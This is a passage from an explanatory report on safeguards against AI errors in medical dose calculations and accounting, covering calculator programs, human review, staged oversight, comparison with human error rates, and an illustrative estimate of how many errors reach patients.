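Having a program do the arithmetic is probably the simplest safeguard, and the medical results suggest it is worth using. But the program needs tests for unusual cases. GPT-5.5's calculators gave the right answer 94.9% of the time when given the correct values, and eight random examples did not expose the hydrocortisone bug.

Human review can catch mistakes in judgement that a calculator cannot. Crypto Accounting Bench recommends keeping it even for models that pass the test, along with comparisons against other records and a way to reverse entries. But the reviewer has to be able to follow the work, and Poeltl and colleagues found that models often wrote deeply nested formulas that were hard to check. They also describe a human mistake from 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet contributed to Barclays buying 179 more assets from Lehman Brothers than it intended.

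Oversight can also loosen in stages as evidence accumulates. For example, a physician might approve every prescription an AI system writes for its first 100 patients, review its decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. Restricting the system to a short list of low-risk treatments would limit the harm from a wrong choice.

Such stages are good at revealing common faults but not rare ones. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such error would be 90% among the first 100 patients and 61% among the first 500. The weekly samples would therefore have to continue for a long time.

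### Human error and evidence of harm

People make many of the same mistakes, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate for the same task, which the medical studies rarely provide. Zhong and colleagues describe manual calculation as prone to error but did not measure how often clinicians get the same calculations wrong. Specialists published MedCalc-Bench with an 18-fold conversion error in its code, but that does not show how often a doctor or pharmacist would make such an error or fail to notice it.

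A model that is more accurate than a person could be more dangerous if its errors are harder to notice or affect more people. A doctor who misremembers a conversion affects their own patients, but a faulty program could affect every hospital that uses it. However, developers can correct the program once for everybody, which is not possible with a common human mistake.

These studies used exam questions, prepared notes, public reports and invented companies, and none followed real patients or clients. Zhong and colleagues state that their system has not been tested in clinical use. The results show that models make errors on tasks resembling real work, but not how many of those errors reach patients or clients.

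How much harm a model's errors cause depends on what happens after the model answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a model's dose calculations are wrong, reviewers miss a tenth of the errors, and a fifth of the missed errors cause harm. The model would then harm one patient in 1,000. If reviewers came to trust the model and missed half of its errors, the same model would harm one in 200. To measure the real rates, hospitals would have to record what the model recommended, what the clinician did and how the patient fared, and compare the outcomes with those of similar patients treated without the model.
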